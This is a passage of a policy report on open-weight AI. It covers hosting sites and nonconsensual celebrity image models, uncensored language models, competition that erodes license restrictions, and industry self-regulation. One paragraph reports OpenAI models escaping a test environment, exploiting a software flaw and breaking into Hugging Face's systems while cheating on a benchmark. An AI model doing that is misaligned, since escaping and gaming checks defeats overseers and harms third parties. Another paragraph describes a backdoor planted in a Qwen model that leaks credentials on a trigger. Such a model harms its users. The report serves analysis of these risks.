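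The researchers also looked more closely at 15,349 versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out models that hardly anyone used, then read the names and descriptions to judge whom each model was meant to depict. About 2,080 imitated real people, 96% of whom were women. Civitai hosted nearly all of these models, and Hugging Face hosted just under 200.

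Some of the targets were not celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Makers needed as few as 20 photographs of a person, so almost anyone with a social media account could be a target.

Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people make on their own computers. The study therefore can't show how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to sexual images. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but very few "nude". These tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai already prohibited suggestive images of real people, which gave makers a reason not to tag their models honestly.

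Civitai's rule covered the sample images on a model's page but did not forbid the model itself. An uploader could advertise a model of an actress with a modest portrait, and people could download it and make whatever they liked. Hugging Face's policy did not have this gap because it banned content published without the consent of the people represented, but the company evidently waited for complaints before enforcing it.

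Both sites were stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. People who make such models have reason to disguise them, so the sites probably hosted some that the researchers missed. But a site that looks for one kind of model before anyone complains can at least keep it from being offered openly. Civitai had not made the same effort for adult women.

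### What made Civitai ban them

Civitai had faced criticism over these models since 2023. That year it wrote a detailed content policy and sent images made with models of real people to human moderators if the uploader had labeled the model honestly. It also introduced bounties, which let users offer rewards for models of specific people. The supply of celebrity models kept growing, with almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024.

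In the spring of 2025, payment companies began to press Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site responded by banning several kinds of sexual content and making models of real people harder to find and no longer profitable for their makers. Civitai soon announced that it would nevertheless lose card payments on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users would no longer be able to buy memberships or Buzz, the site currency they spend on generating images.

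On May 22, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said that the site had to finish within the week.

New laws probably contributed. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that Civitai also cited regulation in the United States and Europe. Three days before the ban, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. But the payment companies set the one-week deadline, and the timing is hard to explain without them.

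According to Hawkins and colleagues, users had tipped the makers about $1,500 in total for all the celebrity models on Civitai. Losing that income would hardly have stopped the makers, but Civitai needed card payments to run its business.

Payment companies are a crude substitute for a community's own rules. The ban treats a political cartoon like a fake nude, and users had no say in it. Payment companies had also been inconsistent. Two years earlier, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had reported that Stripe served Civitai while refusing customers in the adult industry. Payment companies would also have little influence over military use, since an army can download a model without paying anyone.

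404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face after the ban. Other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions in July 2025, again under pressure from payment processors. Still, 5,000 is less than a sixth of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Some of the rest may have gone to places that nobody has searched, but a casual user would have found far fewer of these models than before the ban. Hugging Face is also harder to browse because it lacks Civitai's galleries of sample images.

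### When the site runs the model

Besides storing models, Hugging Face lets users publish small applications through its Spaces feature. People open these applications in a browser, but they run on computers the company provides, so in principle the company could monitor them much as the developer of a closed model monitors its service.

In June 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven undressed her in response to one simple request, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Of nearly 500 Spaces the researchers reviewed, 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced and none checked what users asked for, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

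The researchers also set up image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and logged users' requests. According to Hassan's letter, 73% of the requests were sexual. More than 80% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person, nearly always a woman, and almost 7% involved a minor. These figures come from visitors to a few image editors and are weak evidence about Hugging Face's users in general, most of whom never edit a photograph there.

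Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. A week after publishing its report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of producing such images. Testing each Space once is much easier than inspecting every image, so the company's answer doesn't explain why it had not run such tests.

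The report quickly drew official attention. Hassan asked the company how it reviews Spaces and how people depicted in such images can notify it. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

### Suing the websites

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs. The sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Chiu sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets the city seek penalties and court orders against businesses that break other laws, including those on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

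In June 2025, Chiu announced a settlement in which one operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. By then, ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible from California. The city did not have to prove that anyone owned a model or had accepted a license, the points on which a releaser's case would probably fail.

The lawsuit shut down some businesses but did not end the trade. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes sites that still reach millions of people and earn millions. Five of the most popular sites in its sample used services from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and six out of ten let visitors log in with a Google account. Such suppliers could pressure the sites as payment companies pressured Civitai.

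### How many uncensored language models there are

The main hosting sites do, however, generally allow language models with their refusals removed. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggested a model was uncensored. By September 2025, he had found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, one ordinary model in Alibaba's Qwen series had 38.4 million.

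New uncensored models appeared faster and faster until late 2024, when growth seemed to slow. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models whose makers cared more about storytelling than about removing refusals. Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the uncensored models and five unmodified ones. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%.

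10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) suggests that the slowdown didn't last. 10a Labs used a language model to sort search results from January 2024 to early March 2026, and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Producers made about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month after that. No human checked the sorting, so the exact totals are uncertain, but a few misclassified models couldn't explain a near-quadrupling.

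A few accounts distribute most of these models, although many people make them. Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads. In 10a Labs' data, three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which run most easily on home computers. Hugging Face could therefore reduce the supply considerably by acting against a handful of users. One of the three accounts, with 936 such copies, has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that its models still circulate. Other registries, such as Ollama, would also keep distributing models if Hugging Face acted.

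10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware, and three quarters as ambiguous. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots.

### What hobbyists say for and against

The programmer Eric Hartford, who makes the popular Dolphin models, argued for uncensored models in a 2023 essay. He wrote that a computer should do what its owner wants, as a car or a knife does, and that the owner is responsible for the result. He objected that a model's refusals reflect the values of a few American companies, although people elsewhere have their own. He also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need a villain who does terrible things, and a researcher may want to start from a model without built-in restrictions and add different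 ones.

These arguments are strongest where the user is the only person affected, as with the novelist who writes a murder. The argument from ownership is weaker for a model of a real woman who never agreed to it, and for crimes that a model could make easier. The comparison with a knife doesn't settle the second case, because societies restrict some tools but not others.

In April 2026, members of the US House attended a demonstration of uncensored models. Representative Andy Ogles said afterward that he was frightened by how available such software was on "kind of the black market". WYSU (2026) pointed out that people get these models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets.

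Hobbyists set some limits of their own. Civitai's early users complained on Reddit about models of girls who looked underage, and wanted the site to act. The major sites ban sexual material involving children outright, and few people publicly defend such material. People agree much less about images of adults. When Civitai started removing celebrity models in 2023, users filled its forum with complaints, and one called the images fan art and warned of a slippery slope.

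The dispute over GPT-4chan was about a different question, whether a harmful model is wrong in itself or only when somebody uses it badly. An anonymous user on Hugging Face objected to the removal because "a model is a tool". A researcher could use GPT-4chan to train software that detects hate speech. Critics mostly objected to what Kilcher had done with the model. In an open letter, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, but condemned him for using it on people who didn't know they were talking to a machine.

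Hugging Face could remove the model but could do nothing about the 30,000 posts Kilcher's program had made on another site. Hosting sites are usually in this position, since they control the file but the harm happens elsewhere.

### What hosts have and releasers lack

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations, often without much help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified conditions that the successful ones tended to share, including clear membership, monitoring of members' behavior, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated or serious violations. The Japanese villages she described, for example, hired guards to patrol the common land, and a guard might let a first offender go in exchange for some sake.

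| Condition | Hosting site | Releaser of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Uploaders need an account, though many downloaders don't | Anyone with a copy can use it, and most are unknown |
| Monitoring | Can inspect uploads, receive reports and test hosted applications | Sees little beyond a download count |
| Graduated sanctions | Labels, lower ranking, removal, suspension | Public criticism or a lawsuit |

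Hosting sites meet these conditions only in part. In a fishery, the people harmed by cheating are other fishers, who are on the water every day and have good reason to watch for it. Most of the women whom Civitai's models imitated were not members of the site and may never have known about it. The members who could see the models were often the ones who wanted them, which may be why user reports did so little until payment companies stepped in.

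Ostrom also found that rules work better when the people who must follow them can help change them. GitHub came closest to this in 2021. It had removed code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's email software, and security researchers protested because they use such code to test defenses. GitHub proposed a broad rule against malware, consulted its users, and adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver attacks. Civitai's users had no opportunity to help change its rules in 2025.

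The biggest difference from a shared fishery is that models can be copied. A fisher whom the others exclude loses access to the fish, while a banned uploader can take the same models to another site within an hour. A ban from Hugging Face can still shrink the uploader's audience, because most people look for models there. But as early as 2023, Gorwa and Veale listed a marketplace called Shoggoth that ran on its users' own computers, with no content policy and no known home country.

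## How commercial competition changes licenses and safety practice

An uploader banned from one hosting site can move to another. A customer who dislikes a model's license can also choose a different model, and by 2026 there were many open-weight models of similar quality. A developer that restricts the use of its model can therefore lose business, even from customers who never planned to do anything the license forbids.

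### What a restriction costs its author

Suppose a hospital group wants to use Heron's aerial-photograph model to find landing sites for its helicopters. Its lawyers still have to read Heron's ban on military use, decide whether flying wounded soldiers would violate it, and work out what the group must require of its contractors. If a rival offers a similar model under Apache 2.0, which the lawyers already know, they will probably recommend the rival.

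Google seems to have had customers like this in mind when it changed the license of its Gemma models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* had required users to follow a separate policy on prohibited uses. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) praises that license for its "well-understood terms".

Unfamiliar license terms raise questions that only the developer can answer. Moonshot AI's July 2025 license for Kimi K2 added one sentence to the MIT license, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. In *A new kind of badgeware license*, a post on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether using Kimi to clean a dataset for another model would count, what "derivative works" meant, and how anyone would count monthly users when the license allowed sublicensing.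 A list of forbidden uses can raise many more such questions than a rule about displaying a name.

*Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a survey of new releases, describes a similar problem with the license for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Brand and Lambert, 2026). The license sets a condition for large companies and their "affiliates" but doesn't define that word. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines, so the two versions may cover different companies.

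The GPL's ban on extra conditions may also rule out a restricted model for products that include GPL code.

It is hard to tell how many users a developer loses by using a custom license. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, compares two models that Z.ai published in August 2026. By September 2, GLM-5.3, which has a custom license, had 94,403 downloads, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the MIT license, had 441,348. But Flash is also less than half the size of GLM-5.3, which lets many more people run it.

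Forkast sees the same pattern among Chinese models generally and thinks Kimi K3's custom license has held it back. But by Forkast's figures, Kimi K3 had 2.78 million downloads, about six times as many as Flash, though it had also been available for longer. To isolate the effect of a license, someone would have to compare two models that are similar apart from their licenses.

### Two developers and one clause

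An example with invented numbers shows how competition could remove a restriction that every developer wants to keep. Suppose Heron has one rival, Osprey, whose model is equally good, and both licenses ban military use. Each company earns $10 million a year from hosting and support. If only one company drops the ban, cautious customers switch to it, so it earns $14 million and the other earns $6 million. If both drop the ban, customers have no reason to switch, and each company earns $10 million again.

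The founders of both companies dislike the idea of armies using their models, and each company would give up $3 million a year to prevent it. An army needs only one of the two models, so each company gets that $3 million in value only if both keep the ban. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Osprey keeps the ban | Osprey drops the ban |
|---|---|---|
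| Heron keeps the ban | Heron 13, Osprey 13 | Heron 6, Osprey 14 |
| Heron drops the ban | Heron 14, Osprey 6 | Heron 10, Osprey 10 |

If Osprey keeps the ban, Heron gets 14 by dropping its own and 13 by keeping it. If Osprey drops the ban, Heron gets 10 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. Heron therefore does better by dropping the ban whatever Osprey does, and the same is true of Osprey. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the ban and get 10, although each would get 13 if both kept it.

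The example assumes that armies obey licenses. If they don't, the bans are worth less than $3 million to the founders, and both companies have even more reason to drop them.

### What would keep the clause

The result changes if enough customers want the ban. Suppose some universities and city governments pay extra for a supplier that can prove it keeps armies from using its models, which earns any company with the ban another $2 million a year. If both companies keep the ban, each now gets $15 million, and neither can gain by dropping it alone. But if Osprey drops it, Heron gets $8 million by keeping it and $10 million by dropping it, so each company will keep the ban only while it trusts the other to do the same.

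If the extra income is $5 million, Heron does better by keeping the ban, whatever Osprey does. It gets $18 million instead of $14 million if Osprey keeps the ban, and $11 million instead of $10 million if Osprey drops it. A $5 million fine for dropping the ban would have the same effect, but someone would need the authority to impose it.

Standard wording would also help, because lawyers would get used to it and fewer customers would switch. Suppose only $1 million of revenue moved to a company that was alone in dropping the ban. As long as Osprey kept the ban, Heron would then get 13 by keeping it and 11 by dropping it. But if Osprey dropped it, Heron would still do better by dropping it too.

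Repeated releases give the companies another reason to cooperate. If Heron drops the ban this year, it gains $1 million, but Osprey will probably drop it next year, and Heron then loses $3 million every year. So two patient companies that can read each other's licenses might both keep the ban. A newcomer whose founders don't mind military use would upset this arrangement, because it has nothing to lose when the others drop their bans. Restoring the ban later wouldn't help much, since armies could keep using the versions released without it.

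### How the main licenses changed

The licenses of the main model families allow a rough test of this reasoning. The table separates bans on certain uses, which protect the public, from commercial terms, which mostly protect the developer's revenue. It compares the terms of each family's recent releases with its terms in 2023, or with those of an early open release if the family had no open release that year.

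| Family | Forbidden uses, early | Forbidden uses, recent | Commercial terms, early | Commercial terms, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Muse (Meta) | A list that includes military use (Llama 2) | No list (Muse Glimmer) | Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users | None (Muse Glimmer) |
| Gemma (Google) | A list (2024) | No list (Gemma 4) | None | None |
| GLM (Z.ai) | Military and illegal use (ChatGLM-6B) | No list (GLM-5.3) | No commercial use | Security review for hosts above $10 billion in yearly revenue |
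| Qwen (Alibaba) | No list | No list in the Apache 2.0 models | Alibaba's permission above 100 million monthly users | Revenue limit on the largest model |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | No list (K2, 2025) | No list (K3) | Large products must show the model's name | The same, and hosts above $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement |
| Mistral | No list (Mistral 7B) | No list (Devstral 2, December 2025) | None | Revenue limit on Devstral 2, none on its smaller version |
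| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No list (2025) | No list | None | None |
| Nemotron and other Nvidia models | No removing safety guardrails without a substitute (2025) | No list under OpenMDW, which Nvidia chose for four families | None | None |

Meta, Google and Z.ai each started with a list of forbidden uses, but their newest releases in the table have none. DeepSeek dropped its military ban too. According to Brand and Lambert, many Chinese developers adopted the MIT or Apache 2.0 license in 2025 because DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. This resembles the example in which one developer drops a clause and the others follow.

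The evidence doesn't prove that competition was the cause. Some developers may have concluded that the bans didn't work, and none appears to have said publicly that it lost customers because of a military ban. A few recent licenses still restrict use. Amazon's Ergo has an acceptable use policy, and the Chinese company MiniMax prohibits some uses of its M3 model. Meta's older Llama models keep their original terms.

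### Why commercial terms did better

Commercial terms became more common among the most capable models, even though they are as unfamiliar to lawyers as use restrictions. Willison calls some of them "janky licenses". Legal inconvenience therefore can't be the whole reason use restrictions disappeared. The main difference is that a revenue clause can earn a developer money whatever rivals do, much like the extra $5 million in the example, while a ban on military use drives away customers and any benefit goes to the public.

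Under the license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, for example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3 as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will ask for a share of the revenue.

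Moonshot needs these companies because it can't serve all its users itself, and it had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. The clause doesn't seem to have driven hosts away. On July 27, 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven K3 providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

The agreements expose Moonshot to American regulation. Interconnected cites the former Biden administration official Peter Harrell, who argues that courts might treat downloading open weights as a transfer of information that the government can't easily prohibit. A contract with a Chinese company, however, is plainly a business transaction, so the Commerce Department could try to block it, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

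Moonshot's K3 license requires users to obey the law but does not otherwise limit military use. Its rules on hosting and on displaying the model's name exempt internal use, so they don't apply to an army that runs K3 on its own computers without giving outsiders access.

The clause in the GLM-5.3 license is harder to classify. A company that sells access to the model must pass Z.ai's security review if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", so Z.ai had a reason to care who offers the model. Reviewing hosts also makes sense because they can see requests and block abuse.

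But the clause applies to hosts based on their revenue rather than their risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which have large security teams, would have to pass the review, while a small host with no safeguards would not have to. Z.ai also left the clause out of the license for GLM-5.3-Flash, the more widely downloaded model. The clause is a weak safety measure, though it might serve Z.ai's commercial interests.

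A developer could use hosting agreements to help enforce a peaceful-purpose pledge, at least against armies that rely on a host. For example, Moonshot could require its hosts to turn away military customers, and could stop dealing with any host that refused.

### Testing against the clock

Safety testing, like a use restriction, can force a developer to choose between caution and competitiveness. A restriction can drive away customers with cautious lawyers, while an extra month of testing can give a rival time to release a better model. This may help explain why the RAND review found only one model family in 37 whose evaluations met all the review's criteria.

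Competition doesn't always prevent developers from delaying a release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 even though Moonshot had just published those of Kimi K3. Z.ai released them on August 25, three days before its own deadline, according to noze. A developer that sells hosted access to its model during testing loses less by delaying the release of the weights.

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3-Flash less cautiously. It first offered the model free on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without revealing who had made it. Brand and Lambert write that users spent days guessing, which built excitement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then confirmed the model was its own and released the weights. The anonymity helped market the model, but until Z.ai identified itself, users couldn't know whose safety testing they were relying on.

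### Opening and closing the weights

Competition has also pushed developers both to publish weights and to withhold them. A developer without an established audience has much to gain from publishing them. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but according to Interconnected, the model attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones.

American export controls give Chinese developers a further reason to publish their weights by limiting their access to advanced chips. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says that once a developer publishes its weights, other companies can run the model on computers they have already paid for.

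In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. State of AI describes the release as part of a contest with China, in which keeping models closed may protect a technical lead but lose developers to rivals. OpenAI limited what it gave away, since gpt-oss was only about as good at reasoning as the company's small o4-mini model. Two months later, investors including Nvidia invested $2 billion in Reflection AI, an American start-up that presents itself as a Western answer to DeepSeek.

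In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as the company's first AI model without open weights. On August 10 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. Only five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta also promised to publish its weights, according to Patience (2026) in *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

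Meta had commercial reasons to release open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* notes that running AI models had become more expensive and that businesses wanted more control over them. Patience, an industry analyst, sees open weights as a way for Meta to get its AI onto other companies' devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that on the day of the release, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay criticizing American restrictions that he said benefit foreign laboratories.

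Meta also announced an independent board for decisions about releasing models. The board could provide the outside check that OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss lacked, if it has the power to stop a release.

Alibaba also became more open in 2026. It had offered its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud service, but that summer it published the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-2.4T. Brand and Lambert found the release surprising.

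Governments may now limit what developers publish more than competition does. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely followed coding leaderboard within a day of its release on July 16. The next day, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also warned of AI's risks. But the week before, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In October, China announced draft export controls, which CNAS interpreted as a possible shift away from open weights.

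American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Neither this plan nor China's plan for export controls was a peaceful-purpose rule. The export controls would keep models from foreigners but not from China's own army, and the American ban would not stop anyone other than US companies from downloading them.

### The July 2026 letter

The reports of an American ban led to the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says that Microsoft organized the letter and that 235 companies and organizations had signed it by early August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined later.

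Most signatories would lose money if open-weight models became scarce. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips for running models. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers for the same purpose, and companies such as DoorDash and Replit can use open-weight models to reduce their AI costs. Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models. This shared financial interest explains why so many competitors agreed, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

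The letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can find and repair weaknesses first. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power and shared datasets. The signatories make no commitments of their own about testing or licenses, so the letter is lobbying rather than self-governance.

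Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls it the industry's clearest public skeptic of the most capable open-weight models. In its response, Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop criminals, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

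Anthropic supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against the large-scale use of closed models' outputs to train competing models, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It has commercial interests here too, since it sells access to closed models and the first two measures would slow some of its competitors. The testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic.

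The two sides disagree most clearly about whether broad access will help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. An attacker with a capable enough model might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, because a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. A company that can't send its code to an outside provider may also need an open-weight model to search for flaws. But attackers get the same model, and many organizations are slow to install patches.

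In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The letter's supporters can argue that a developer lost control of models running on its own systems, while skeptics can answer that anyone could direct models this capable at a target if their weights were public. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's response includes data on whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights. Anthropic proposes testing models before release to settle the question.

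### What happened to the chemical industry's code

The chemical industry has tried self-governance for much longer. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. In 1989, the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

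King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program reduced pollution, using official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of production.

The study found that companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than other companies, and in some analyses more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but the reductions sped up after 1990 because of companies outside the program.

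The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that members did no better. The first finding lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, and their models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions.

King and Lenox suggest that membership concealed poor performance. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which members were making an effort, so a company could benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. Companies also joined partly to protect the industry's reputation, which an association can do by changing public perceptions instead of reducing pollution. Open-weight developers that sign a joint pledge could likewise improve their reputations without changing their practices.

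Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research crediting an industry institute with reducing the risk of accidents at American plants. The industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored the institute. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation programs may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Trade associations are badly placed to impose penalties, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors can punish one another. Heron and Osprey could face the same antitrust problem if they agreed to fine whichever one dropped its ban.

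The chemical industry later strengthened its Responsible Care program. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program that required outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

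Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission. But no one collects figures on the harm that people do with each model, so outsiders have no equivalent of the emissions reports that King and Lenox used.

### What buyers ask for

Buyers can also raise standards by refusing products that don't meet them. In 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains that these businesses may have to provide the monitoring and safeguards that would come from the provider of a closed model.

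Under the guidance, buyers should check where a model came from before they test how it behaves. Developers can sign a model cryptographically, which lets buyers confirm that the file is identical to the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, buyers should record its integrity as an open risk.

Testing alone can miss a deliberate change to a model. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the altered model encountered its trigger inside a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

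Signing is a good candidate for a standard that spreads through the market, because it requires little of developers and business customers want it. NVIDIA already signs all the models it hosts in its catalog. If large buyers start rejecting unsigned files, other developers will have a commercial reason to sign theirs.

Signatures could even help a license restriction survive copying. A buyer who checks the hobbyist's copy of Heron's model would learn that it isn't Heron's original file, and might then go to Heron's page, where the license is posted.

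But the guidance covers risks to the buyer: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. A hospital has good reason to demand a model without a backdoor, but the developer's ban on armies using other copies doesn't make the hospital safer. Few customers are therefore likely to pay Heron the extra money that kept the ban in place in the example.

Claude's rise in the app store after Anthropic's refusal suggests that some people reward a developer for limiting military use. Those users could switch to Anthropic's service, but people who download Heron's free model pay Heron nothing, whatever they think of its license. The US Department of Defense also demands that its suppliers allow "all lawful uses", so a developer that wants its business has a reason to drop its ban on military use.
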